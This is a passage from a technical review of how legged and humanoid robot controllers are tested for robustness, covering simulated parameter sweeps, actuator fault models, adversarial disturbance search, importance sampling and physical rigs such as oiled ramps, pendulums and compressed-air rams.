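Kim also tested two more arms with suction grippers, again with 10,000 runs each. The UR5e succeeded in 74.3 percent of runs, the larger UR10e in 61.6 percent and the smaller UR3e in 9.6 percent. The work area was about half a metre from the base, at the limit of the UR3e's reach. These results can't be compared fairly with the Panda's, because the UR5e's sweep left out friction, size, shape and balance, and friction was the strongest predictor of the Panda's failures.

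None of the boundaries has been tested on hardware. Kim plans 500 trials on a real Panda to check whether the equation holds.

### How an average hides a failing cell

In *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a controller that makes the Unitree G1 humanoid copy human movements while adjusting its feet to a height map of the ground. They tested five movements (walking, running, dancing, backflips and cartwheels) on 11 simulated terrains: four slopes of up to 13.5 degrees, four boxes of up to 20 centimetres, and three staircases with risers of 5, 10 and 15 centimetres. They ran 30 trials of each of the 55 combinations, shifting the starting point by up to 20 centimetres.

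The robot completed 94.0 percent of the 1,650 trials and fell in 2.4 percent. In the rest, it stayed up but stopped following the movement. Walking succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of trials on every terrain. Running succeeded in an average of 82 percent across the 11 terrains. On stairs, its success rate dropped from 87 percent with the lowest risers to 73 percent with the middle ones and 30 percent with the tallest.

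A plant manager could not tell from the overall average, or from the average for running, that running had a low success rate on the tallest stairs. The average for those stairs doesn't help much either, because perfect scores for dancing and backflips raised the success rate across the five movements to about 75 percent. The problem is visible only in the cell for running on 15-centimetre risers. Wang, Li and colleagues put the uncertainty of a 30-trial cell at about 10 percentage points, which is far too little to explain the gap.

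The average also depends on how the tester weights the cells. Here they all count equally, so a backflip on a slope counts as much as a walk up a stair. A robot that walked on flat ground in nine trips out of ten and ran up the tallest stairs in the other would score 93 percent, almost the same as the published average, even though it failed seven of every ten runs up those stairs.

Measures of quality can also hide failures by leaving out failed trials. Wang, Li and colleagues report a foot slip of 1.6 centimetres per contact, but only for completed trials, so the figure excludes slips that ended in falls. Their terrain also has no slippery or soft ground, so none of these results apply to an oily ramp.

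A robot can go from success to failure over such a narrow range of conditions that a coarse grid misses the transition. Sripada and Warrier (2025), in *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, built a 25-centimetre robot modelled on TARS, the slab-shaped walking robot in the film *Interstellar*. It can also roll, using its legs as spokes. They trained a controller to roll on flat ground, then tested it in simulation on randomly uneven ground. It rolled stably when the height varied by up to 1 centimetre either way, succeeded about a quarter of the time between 1.25 and 1.5 centimetres, and failed beyond 1.5 centimetres. Testing only at 1 and 2 centimetres would have produced a pass and a failure without showing where between them the change occurred.

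Other controllers decline gradually. *UniReLo* (2026) trained a humanoid to get up from the ground and walk on. With a component of the controller removed for comparison, the robot started face down and succeeded 96 percent of the time on flat ground, 90 percent on gravel, 81 percent on a 10-degree slope and 72 percent on a 15-degree slope. Each figure comes from 200 trials repeated for five random seeds. A tester can't know in advance which kind of decline to expect, so it makes sense to add settings between any two neighbouring ones that give very different results.

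### Weak, locked and delayed joints

A faulty joint is harder to represent in a simulator than a slippery floor. Suppose a knee motor has 80 percent of its strength left. There are at least three ways to simulate that:

- Scale the torque. The motor delivers 80 percent of whatever the controller requests. The knee sags under any load until the position error grows enough to make up the difference.
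- Lower the limit. The motor works normally until the request exceeds 80 percent of its original maximum. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) models faults this way.
- Scale the command. The motor keeps its full strength but moves the knee only 80 percent of the way from its default angle to the requested one.

The differences are largest when the remaining strength is zero. Under the first two models, the knee goes limp. Under the third, it holds its default angle at full strength, which is closer to a locked joint than a limp one. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, scaled the commands in their tests of the Go2 and the two-legged robot Cassie. They call a joint at zero "fully disabled", but Cassie can still stand on a knee in that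 state.

In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested a Go2 with an arm on its back and a controller that estimates which joint has failed and adjusts the robot's posture. They cut the torque of one leg joint at a time to 10 percent or zero, then had the robot walk at 0.4 metres per second and reach for targets, across 1,000 randomized trials. They also simulated locked joints by confining the commanded angle to within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of a fixed position. The table compares their fall rates with those from *SONIC-K1*.

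| Study and robot | Simulated fault | Fall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, quadruped with arm | One joint at 10% torque | 8% on average, 16% for the front left knee |
| Same | One joint at zero torque | 19% on average, 33% for the front left knee |
| Same | One joint locked | 9% on average, 16% for the front left knee |
| *SONIC-K1*, small humanoid | Motors at 70% strength | 2% at most |
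| Same | 20 ms delay | 1.5% |
| Same | 40 ms delay | 44% |

A limp knee caused about twice as many falls as a locked one, which makes sense because a locked leg can still support the robot. The simulated lock is also milder than a jammed gearbox because it restricts only the command, so the joint can still give a little under load.

The choice of controller mattered more than the type of fault. With a comparison controller that had no fault handling, the robot fell in 71 percent of trials with a limp joint and 44 percent with a locked one. The controller failed immediately when the front left knee was weak or limp. Fall rates like these apply only to the combination of robot, controller and task tested, so there is no general figure for a failed knee.

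Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, also found that knee failures were the hardest for the robot to handle. They simulated 1,024 copies of Kyon, a 68-kilogram quadruped, on stepped terrain and cut the power to one random joint in each after five seconds. They then measured how long each robot stayed upright over the next 20 seconds and how well it followed its commands. After a knee failure, Kyon often switched to walking on three legs.

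A humanoid can't do that, so results from quadrupeds are probably optimistic for the tote carrier. Evidence on bipeds is scarcer. Zhang, Wang and Zuo tested Cassie under 1,840 fault conditions on each of two terrains, with one to eight joints degraded. With six to eight joints degraded, an ordinary controller averaged a score of 3.94 and their fault-aware controller averaged 40.50. The reported gain of 928 percent is so large mainly because the ordinary controller's score was close to zero. The score is the total reward for the episode, which combines staying up with following commands, so it doesn't give a fall rate.

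Nearly all these tests introduce one fault into an otherwise working robot, but a worn knee may be weak, loose and slow at once. Zhang, Wang and Zuo list locking, delay and combined sensor and motor faults as future work, and Zhong and colleagues have yet to test several failed joints together.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

A sweep's success rate depends on the ranges the tester chooses. The tote carrier averages 60 percent across its grid, but the same robot and controller would average 84 percent if the friction range started at 0.30 instead of 0.20. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the ranges, and a manufacturer could raise it simply by narrowing them. Publishing the whole grid makes such narrowing easier to spot.

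Most sweeps also vary each quantity independently, although slopes, spills and hot motors tend to occur together in a plant. Suppose one trip in ten crosses a slippery floor and one in ten is made with a weak motor. If the two are unrelated, both occur in one trip in a hundred. If both happen at the end of the shift, they could coincide in one trip in ten, and independent sampling would then test the combination a tenth as often as it occurs. Independent sampling can also waste runs on cases that never occur, such as a large tote that weighs almost nothing. Kim acknowledges this problem in ROBOGATE. One remedy is to sample whole trips from plant records, so that each run uses friction, load and motor temperature values that occurred together, although few plants will have measured all three.

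Errors in the simulator are harder to fix than chance variation, which averages out over many runs. Every run uses the same contact model, the part of the simulator that calculates the forces between foot and floor. If that model gives the foot slightly too much grip, so that a floor with a coefficient of 0.30 behaves like one with 0.35, the tester would measure a success rate of 96 percent on the 6-degree ramp when the true rate is 29 percent. More runs would make the tester more confident in the 96 percent figure without correcting it.

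Repeating the sweep in a different simulator is a partial check on its results. When Wang, Li and colleagues moved their terrain test from Isaac Lab to MuJoCo, the success rate fell by 4.9 percentage points. Gravina and colleagues repeated some of their tests in a second setup that added the timing irregularities of the real robot's communications. Kyon still handled ramps of up to 13 degrees with a failed knee joint.

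Kim reports a much worse result for a model that controls an arm from camera images. It succeeded in 97.65 percent of trials on a standard benchmark in MuJoCo, but in none of ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios in Isaac Sim. A simple scripted controller completed all 68. The objects and camera views differed as well as the physics, so contact forces may have had little to do with the failure. The result still shows how closely a learned controller can depend on the simulator in which it trained.

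Two simulators can also have the same error. If both model the floor as rigid, their results for a robot on a gym mat will agree but may both be wrong.

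## Searching simulation for the worst disturbance

A sweep usually fixes the friction, slope and load for the whole trip, but other disturbances change from moment to moment. A cart may nudge the robot, the inertial sensor may drift, or the navigation software may change the commanded speed, and the effect depends on where the feet are at the time. Some falls happen only after a particular series of small disturbances, and there are far too many possible series to search at random.

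Suppose a force of 66 newtons, a tenth of the tote carrier's weight, pushes it sideways, with the direction chosen at random 50 times a second. Each push delivers 1.32 newton-seconds, so 25 in a row to the left add up to 33 newton-seconds, the same as the shove that forced the robot to take a recovery step. But random pushes mostly cancel, and the total after 25 is typically about 6.6 newton-seconds. All 25 will be to the left in only about one half-second in 34 million.

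A tester could find that case by trying a steady push. It is much harder to find a fall that requires the pushes to change direction in time with the robot's steps, because random pushes are unlikely to match that timing.

### Stating the search as an optimization problem

Adversarial search replaces the random draws with an optimizer. Let s_t be the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, and d_t the disturbance at that step. The search problem is to choose d_0, d_1 and so on, up to the last step, to

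maximize F(s_0, s_1, …, s_T)

subject to s_{t+1} = f(s_t, d_t), |d_t| ≤ ε and |d_t − d_{t−1}| ≤ r

Here f is the simulator with the finished controller running inside it, and F is a score for how badly the robot fails. The bound ε limits the size of each disturbance, and r limits how quickly it can change.

The simplest F is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, but then the optimizer gets no guidance until it finds a fall by chance. Testers therefore give partial credit for tilting or shaking the robot. They also usually train a second neural network, the adversary, instead of optimizing one fixed list of disturbances. The adversary chooses each disturbance based on the robot's current state, so it can adapt if the robot starts on the other foot.

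Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, gave the first full account of this method for learned quadruped controllers. Their adversary loses a point for every step the robot stays up, and gains points for tilt, shaking and joint torques above the limit. With this scoring alone, its disturbances flipped between the two extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do. Adding a penalty for sharp changes in the adversary network's output relative to its input made the attacks smoother.

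When Shi and colleagues gave the adversary the negative of the controller's own score, the adversary made the robot walk badly but never made it fall. A fall scored zero, while bad walking kept lowering the controller's score, so the adversary scored higher by keeping the robot on its feet.

### Attacks on controllers that seemed robust

Shi and colleagues first targeted a simple controller for the ANYmal quadruped, which walked on flat ground without any view of the terrain. They ran four standard push tests, including steady pushes, pushes that changed every two seconds and brief impacts, with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. None caused a failure in 1,000 trials, but the adversary made the robot fall every time under the same force limit.

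People were not much better than random pushes at toppling the simulated robot. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple it by joystick. Three succeeded, and the quickest took an average of 4 seconds per fall, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary slowed to roughly human reaction speed.

The second target was much tougher, a controller from the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics contest held underground. The adversary could change three things:

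- the commanded velocity, by up to 0.5 metres per second forwards or sideways and 0.5 radians per second in turning
- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3 degrees about each axis
- the force on each foot, by up to 15 newtons, about 3 percent of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot

The adversary could not change any value by more than a tenth of its maximum in 0.02 seconds, so it needed at least 0.4 seconds to move the orientation error from one extreme to the other. Within these limits, no single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but every combination of two types did. On simulated stairs, the adversary turned the robot towards an edge, then toppled it.

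Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on a real ANYmal on flat ground, changing only the commands and the orientation estimate. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and on hardware, where an early stop prevented a full fall. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed up in both. The agreement is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of ground and did not measure how often the robot failed. They left out the foot forces because they could not reproduce them accurately, so the part of the attack that depends most on simulated contact has not been checked on hardware.

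### Retraining and attacking again

The same adversary can help repair the controller. Shi and colleagues continued training the controller in simulation, with a 5 percent chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. Newly trained adversaries then failed to topple the robot in simulation or on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The average speed error changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four terrains, so the controller did not become noticeably more cautious.

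The retrained controller also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost it. The adversary had not created either surface, so the retraining probably did more than protect against one attack. Some of the improvement may have come from training for longer.

A failed attack does not prove that the controller is safe. In an experiment with the simple controller, the first adversary could push to only one side. After the controller was retrained, a new adversary that could push both ways toppled the robot from the other side. Even without such a restriction, each search tends to settle on one strategy, so a few searches may miss some weaknesses. When Shi and colleagues changed the adversary's score, they found other failures, including the body hitting a front leg and a knee exceeding its torque limit.

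### Later searches, including on humanoids

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, extended the method to the Unitree G1. Their adversary also chooses when to act. If b_t is 1 when it attacks and 0 when it doesn't, the search gains another constraint:

Σ b_t ≤ N

where N is the number of steps it may disturb. In practice, they charge the adversary a small penalty for each attack. It can change the sensor readings, the map of the ground ahead, the joint commands, the motor gains and the torques. On flat ground it seldom acted, but in one run it attacked just as the robot was about to climb a stair, and the robot fell.

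They gave the adversary the same bounds as the random disturbances. The table shows success rates in simulation.

| How the controller trained | Success with random disturbances | Success against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Against the adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Random disturbances alone would have made the second controller look nearly as good as the third. The 95.7 percent figure calls for some caution, because a controller that has learned to withstand one adversary may still fail against a new one. Unlike Shi and colleagues, Zhang, Cao and colleagues do not describe training a new adversary for this comparison.

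They compared the second and third kinds of controller on real terrain, with 20 trials each, but did not attack the real G1. Adversarial training raised the number of successes from 9 to 17 on stairs and from 11 to 18 on slopes, with smaller gains on gravel, sand and grass. This suggests that the simulated weaknesses mattered in practice, but it does not confirm that any particular attack would work on the real G1.

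Another approach is to search for difficult ground. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) built simulated terrains from eight adjustable bumps and hollows, described by 64 numbers. Their optimizer sorts terrains by the mix of problems they cause, such as stumbling, hard foot impacts or drifting off course, and keeps the hardest terrain of each type so that the search doesn't settle on a single weakness. After about eight hours on two graphics cards, it had collected 930 terrains for the two-legged robot Cassie, 598 of which had made the robot's pelvis hit the ground at least once.

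On one terrain, Cassie veered to one side on a raised platform, but only when the platform had a particular width. A few hand-built test courses could easily have missed this. To avoid keeping flukes, Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues ran each terrain 20 times with slightly different starts and gave lower scores to terrains with inconsistent results.

Testers may also be able to find likely failures without simulating them. *OneSteer* (2026) describes a humanoid controller that plans a short movement from a random input. If different random inputs produce very different plans for the same movement, the controller will probably struggle with that movement. The method ranked 7,884 recorded movements by risk, and the simulated robot could not follow 90 percent of the riskiest 2 percent. For the tote carrier, this ranking could show which ways of lifting or turning to test first, but the method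 does not search for pushes or sensor errors.

Two other 2025 papers, *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, tested learned attacks on simulated quadrupeds. Some humanoid researchers still rely on fixed push tests. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, for example, measured the impulse at which their robot's success rate fell to 80 percent. (The "adversarial" in the paper's full title refers to a training method.)

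### Estimating how often a failure happens

An adversary that topples a robot every time shows that the robot can fall, but not how often it will fall in normal use. Estimating that rate requires counting falls across a representative sample of the conditions the robot will meet.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how many episodes it takes to find a failure and to estimate the failure rate for a simulated humanoid trained to stand. A typical controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need over 300,000 episodes, more than the training had used, for a 95 percent chance of seeing one fall. The researchers instead trained a network to predict which starting postures were risky, using data from earlier, weaker versions of the controller, which fell more often. With this network, they typically found a fall in 33 episodes, about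 3,100 times fewer than with random testing. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent confidence, still took 15,000 episodes, only 34 times fewer than with random testing.

They made the estimate by importance sampling, which runs risky conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for it. If condition x has probability p(x) in normal use and q(x) in the test, each failure under that condition counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

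estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ c_i · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

where n is the number of runs and c_i is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the tote carrier's trips crosses oil, and the robot falls on a fifth of those trips and never on a dry floor. Its true failure rate is 2 in 10,000 trips. A thousand ordinary runs would have an 82 percent chance of containing no falls. If the tester makes half of the 1,000 runs oily, about 100 of the 500 oily runs will end in a fall. Oil is then 500 times as common as on real trips, so each fall counts as 1/500 of a fall. The 100 falls become 0.2 falls in 1,000 runs, or 2 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. The estimate is typically within about 10 percent of the truth. Ordinary testing would need roughly 550,000 runs to be as precise.

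The method is weakest for conditions that it samples less often than they normally occur. Dry trips are now half as common as in normal operation, so each dry fall would count double. If the robot falls on one dry trip in 1,000, its true overall failure rate is about 12 in 10,000. But there is a 61 percent chance that 500 dry runs will include no falls, and the estimate will then be about six times too low. If the tester leaves out dry trips altogether, the method can never count falls on them. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns of the same problem when test conditions don't cover the normal ones.

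He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, applied importance sampling to a simulated Unitree Go2 on ground with bumps and hollows. They counted falls, collisions, getting stuck and running out of time as failures. The original controller failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so 120,000 ordinary runs would have produced about 43 failures. With importance sampling, about the same number of runs produced at least 681. They kept a small chance of drawing each bump or hollow on their list so that they wouldn't completely miss any type of ground.

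Long runs make the weights less stable. When the tester changes the odds at every step, a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. He and colleagues weighted only the starting positions in 50 trials of a real robot arm, but the weights were still so uneven that the trials were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones.

### Could the worst case happen in a plant?

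The main objection to adversarial search is that its worst cases may never occur. The search can time a disturbance to a particular footfall, while disturbances on a plant floor aren't timed to the robot's gait. Bounding each disturbance doesn't solve this, because a series of individually ordinary disturbances can still be very improbable, like the 25 pushes to the left.

Shi and colleagues chose their limits from field experience. When they compared ANYmal's orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements on a flat indoor floor, the errors peaked at almost 3 degrees. They conclude that the risk of such a failure in operation is not negligible. The measurement shows that errors of that size occur, but not that they occur in the harmful order, and Shi and colleagues do not estimate how often that would happen. However, real errors are not independent of one another, because orientation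 errors tend to grow when the ground is slippery or something hits the robot, which is when it is least able to tolerate them.

Adaptive stress testing, a method that researchers have used on autonomous vehicles, deals with the objection more directly. Instead of the worst failure, it looks for the most likely one. As *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) puts it formally, the search must

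maximize P(s_0, d_0, …, s_T, d_T) subject to s_T being a failure

where P is the probability of the whole sequence. If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, this favours the failure with the smallest sum of squared disturbances. The difficulty is in knowing P. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) assumes that disturbances are independent from one moment to the next, but an oily floor that is slippery now will still be slippery a fiftieth of a second later.

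A second objection is that the optimizer may exploit errors in the simulator. Controllers already do this. In *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a humanoid controller that finished the test courses in its training simulator did worse in the manufacturer's more accurate simulator and on hardware. An adversary trained the same way could also learn to topple a robot by exploiting a flaw in the simulator's contact model.

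As with sweeps, a second simulator provides a partial check. In *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) let the optimizer switch between fast, rough simulators and a slower, more accurate one. This found failures with less computing than using the accurate simulator alone, but they tested it on standard simulated control problems, not on legged robots.

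The best reply to both objections is to treat the worst case as a lead to investigate. Suppose a search finds that the tote carrier falls when its orientation estimate tips backwards just as a foot lands on the ramp. Engineers can check whether the estimate ever drifts that far on the real robot. They can also replace the adversary's sequence with a steady error of realistic size and vary its timing over many runs. If the robot falls only when the error arrives within a single 20-millisecond window, the case probably matters little in practice. If it falls across a wide range of timings, the controller has a weakness that conditions in the plant could plausibly expose.

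Engineers can repeat a sensor error on the physical robot by changing a number in its software. Pushes and slips are harder to repeat, because the robot has to meet a real force or slippery surface at the right moment in its stride.

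## Physical tests on slippery floors, ramps and push rigs

Physical tests use the real floor, motors and gearboxes instead of a simulator's models of them, but their conditions are hard to repeat. An oil film thins as a robot walks through it, a person can't push with exactly the same force each time, and a fall may leave the robot unfit for the next trial. Testers therefore put much of their effort into rigs that keep the conditions constant and protect the robot from damage.

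### Roof tiles on a tilting ramp

Dettmar and Roennau tested a Unitree Go2 on an adjustable ramp covered with the most common roof tile in Germany. They first measured the grip of the robot's rubber feet. An industrial arm pressed a foot onto a tile with 60 newtons, about the load on one foot during walking, then dragged it 100 millimetres and recorded the resisting force. Over ten repeats, the coefficient of sliding friction averaged 1.14 on the flat parts of the tile and 1.43 on the curved parts. They could not reliably measure static friction because the soft, hollow rubber deformed before it slipped.

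The table compares the slope limit calculated from the flat-tile friction with the steepest slope the robot managed. For the standing test, the researchers placed the Go2 facing uphill and raised the ramp until the robot lost its balance, repeating this for a total of ten trials.

| Task | Limit | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, calculated from friction | 48.8° | |
| Climbing, according to the manufacturer | 40° | |
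| Standing while the ramp tilts | 27.6° | A front foot slipped and the robot moved its legs |
| Walking uphill | Frequent falls at 25° | Feet slipped off abruptly |
| Lying down and getting up, facing up or down the slope | 11° | The centre of mass moved outside the feet |
| Lying down and getting up, facing sideways | 7° | The same |

A robot standing at 27.6 degrees needs an average friction coefficient of only 0.52, less than half of what the arm measured. The Go2 slipped because of how it distributed force among its feet. As the ramp steepened, the robot's weight shifted towards its back feet, so the front feet pressed less firmly on the tiles. A lightly loaded foot keeps its grip only if it also pushes less along the surface, but the Go2's controller did not adapt to the slope. A front foot always slipped first. The robot then moved its legs automatically, apparently in response to the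 slip or the unusual joint angles, and that movement was the main cause of the loss of balance.

For the walking test, Dettmar and Roennau tracked markers on the feet with motion-capture cameras and added up every backward movement a foot made while staying at the same height. According to their fitted curves, a back foot slid about 1 centimetre in total with the ramp level. At 25 degrees, it slid about 10 centimetres and advanced only about 37 centimetres. The 10-centimetre figure is probably too low, because they left out runs that ended in a fall.

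Some of the slipping had little to do with the slope, since a foot that landed on the edge between two rows of tiles could slide off even on level ground. A robot carrying totes would meet similar edges at a drain cover, a cable ramp or the lip of a loading dock, and a friction coefficient measured on smooth concrete doesn't account for them.

The steepest slope on which a robot can get up after a fall also matters in a plant. The Go2 got up using a fixed sequence of movements that did not adjust for the slope, so after a harmless fall on a 12-degree ramp, someone would still have to fetch it. When it faced sideways, its limit was 7 degrees, only one degree steeper than the ramp on the tote carrier's route.

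### An oiled sheet and a heavy load

*Beyond Domain Randomization* includes one of the few physical tests of a biped on oil. The robot, a TRON 1, weighs about 19 kilograms and balances on two point-like feet. In one test it carried a 15-kilogram load fixed to its torso, about 80 percent of its weight, and in the other it walked on a plastic sheet coated with oil. The ordinary controller, which had trained with at most 3 extra kilograms and with friction coefficients no lower than 0.4, failed every trial in both tests. Under the load, the body sagged and the steps lost their rhythm.

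The researchers then adapted the controller to each condition. They ran 20 different versions of it on the robot, under the load or on the oil, and collected about 30 minutes of data. They used the data to correct a neural network that predicts the robot's next movement, then continued training the controller inside that network without using the robot again. After adaptation, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but a rise from no successes to four or five is unlikely to be due to chance.

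The researchers tested each adapted controller in the same condition its data came from, and they tested the load and the oil separately. The results therefore don't show how a robot would cross an oil patch while holding a tote out in front of it, without 30 minutes of practice at that combination.

A plant manager cannot compare an oiled plastic sheet with a spill on concrete without measuring the friction of both. Estimating friction from the robot's own movements can be very inaccurate. In a simulated version of the slippery test, a standard fitting method estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. A controller trained for the estimated value then failed every segment of the walk. Dragging a foot across the floor with a known force, as Dettmar and Roennau did, is slower but much safer.

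### Why a kick is a poor test

For years, researchers demonstrated a robot's balance by kicking it or shoving it with a hockey stick. A person can't repeat such a push exactly, because its speed, direction, point of contact and duration all vary. The duration depends partly on the robot, since a hand stays in contact until the robot moves away. A robot that gives way easily therefore receives a different push from one that resists, even if the person tries to push both the same way. Simulated pushes are repeatable but often unrealistic, because many apply a force in a fixed direction even when the robot turns.

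One alternative is the pendulum rig that Monteleone, Negrello and colleagues (2023) describe in *A method to benchmark the balance resilience of robots*. A motor raises a weighted bar, and a clutch releases it to swing into the robot's chest. The motor can also drive the bar to push rhythmically or with slowly growing force. The team ran more than 1,100 tests on a humanoid with two wheels instead of legs.

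Monteleone and colleagues had planned to define each impact by its energy and peak force, assuming that contact time was constant. But the contact time changed with the energy, and the peak force changed with it. Impulse was a better measure, but in trials on a dummy it was only about 59 percent of the calculated value. The calculation had assumed rigid bodies and a pendulum that stopped dead on impact. Testers therefore need to measure each push instead of relying on the rig's settings. Monteleone and colleagues also repeat every setting ten times, because whether a borderline push topples the robot can depend on which way it is leaning.

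### A compressed-air ram for a humanoid

*Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) adopts a machine from injury research that laboratories had already used on crash-test dummies and hockey helmets. Compressed air drives a 6.4-kilogram ram in a straight line. Between 1.5 and 4.4 metres per second, the ram's top speed was within 0.1 metres per second of the speed expected for the pressure setting. The centre of the ram's face was 99 centimetres above the floor, level with the torso of Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics.

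Digit stepped in place facing the ram under three controllers in turn. The first calculated the robot's steps and joint torques from a simplified model of walking. The second chose movements with a learned planner and carried them out with a similar calculation. The third was an older version of the manufacturer's own controller. Under that controller, Digit would stand still if commanded not to move, so an operator kept it stepping with a stream of tiny speed commands.

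The testers started at a pressure of about 50 pounds per square inch and raised it to as much as 95. To protect the robot, they stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row. This gave 36 impacts: 13 for the model-based controller, 9 for the partly learned one and 14 for the manufacturer's.

Digit did best with the model-based controller, withstanding an impact of 26.4 newton-seconds from a ram moving at about 4.1 metres per second. Weng and colleagues point out that this is roughly the momentum of an Olympic boxer's straight punch. In simulation, an Atlas R1 with Zhang and colleagues' controller withstood 280 newton-seconds, more than ten times as much. The robots, directions and durations all differed, so the gap doesn't show that Atlas would do ten times better against the ram.

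Weng and colleagues define the severity of a push by the ram's momentum at contact. They argue that force would be an unfair measure because it depends on how long the contact lasts, which depends partly on the robot. For example, the ram slowed down faster against Digit under the manufacturer's controller than under the model-based one. The tester almost entirely controls the ram's momentum before contact, but this isn't quite the same as the impulse the robot receives. A 6.4-kilogram ram arriving at 4 metres per second has a momentum of 25.6 newton-seconds. If it bounces back at 0.5 metres per second, the robot receives an impulse of 28.8 newton-seconds.

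### When a harder push does less harm

The most useful findings were the inconsistent outcomes at similar impact speeds. Under the partly learned controller, Digit recovered from an impact at 3.214 metres per second and fell after one at 3.216. Under the manufacturer's controller, it fell at 3.89, recovered at 4.23 and fell again at 4.26.

Such tiny differences in speed cannot explain the outcomes, so something about the robot must have differed. Weng and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the timing of the steps is a plausible one, because a robot stepping in place always sways a little. Suppose a push adds 0.5 metres per second to the tote carrier's speed. If the robot was already swaying in that direction at 0.1 metres per second, its capture point, the spot where it must step to stop, is 19 centimetres away. If it was swaying the other way at the same speed, the capture point is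 only 13 centimetres away. A robot that can step at most 16 centimetres in time would recover only in the second case.

No single number separates safe pushes from dangerous ones, so the tester has to repeat each level and report the share of falls. The hardest push a robot has survived is a poor substitute because it tends to increase with the number of attempts. If a certain push topples a robot four times out of five, the robot has a 20 percent chance of recovering in one attempt but a 67 percent chance of recovering at least once in five. Stopping the test after two falls in a row biases the result downward. At a level where the robot falls half the time, there is a one-in-four chance that the first two trials both end in falls and stop the test.

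A tester could remove some of the variation by firing the ram at a chosen point in the stride. Weng and colleagues consider this unfair for rating a robot, since the rhythm of its steps is part of its design. But it would be very useful for diagnosis, because an engineer checking a weakness found by adversarial search needs to deliver the push at the moment the search identified.

Testers can also learn more from each push by measuring how much it disturbed the robot, since a robot that stays up but ends half a metre off its path might still walk into a rack. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use data from a test in which a pendulum struck a Go2. The data show how far the robot had moved and turned by the time it settled. The test followed a draft method from the standards body ASTM, which began work on *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection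 Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) because no standard existed.

### Different feet, extra weight and a soft mat

Changes to the robot itself can matter as much as changes to its surroundings. Cha and colleagues gave the humanoid TOCABI feet that behaved differently on the ground from those in training, added 3 kilograms to each leg, and mounted extra batteries weighing about 3 kilograms each on its body. Weight on a foot is harder to manage than the same weight on the trunk because the leg has to speed it up and stop it at every step.

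The researchers also had TOCABI walk across a gym mat at 0.4 metres per second, using controllers trained with three different methods. Every version of the domain-randomized controller fell. Some versions trained with random forces added to the joints crossed the mat, while others fell or veered badly off course. The researchers' own method adds joint torques that vary with what the robot is doing, and every version trained that way got across. Controllers from all three methods had followed commands about equally well on the ordinary laboratory floor, so testing only there would have given no reason to prefer one.

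The versions trained with the random-force method differed only in their random starts, but some could cross the mat and others could not. Buyers therefore can't rely on a test of one version if the manufacturer ships another or retrains the controller in a software update.

Cha and colleagues compare results only for the mat, so the comparison gives little idea of how much trouble the new feet or the batteries caused on their own. The mat is still a reasonable stand-in for part of a factory, because many plants put thinner cushioned matting where people stand to work, and a robot that takes over a workstation may have to stand on it.

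### What worn joints do to a gait

Most laboratory tests use a robot in good condition, but joints loosen with wear. B-Human's *Sensor Analysis*, a technical page from a German robot football team, reports up to 0.3 degrees of play in the joints that bend a new robot's legs forwards and backwards, except the hips, which can have up to 1 degree. A worn robot had about 5 degrees in one knee and 4 in one ankle. For a body 1 metre above the ankle, 4 degrees of play allows 7 centimetres of movement that the motor doesn't control. The football robots are much shorter, so they move less far, but they also have smaller feet.

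When the worn leg took the robot's weight, its knee stuck. It later moved about the right amount, but from the wrong starting angle. A new robot does this too, though less severely. The team reports that a robot with this much play is much more likely to end up tilted far forwards or backwards.

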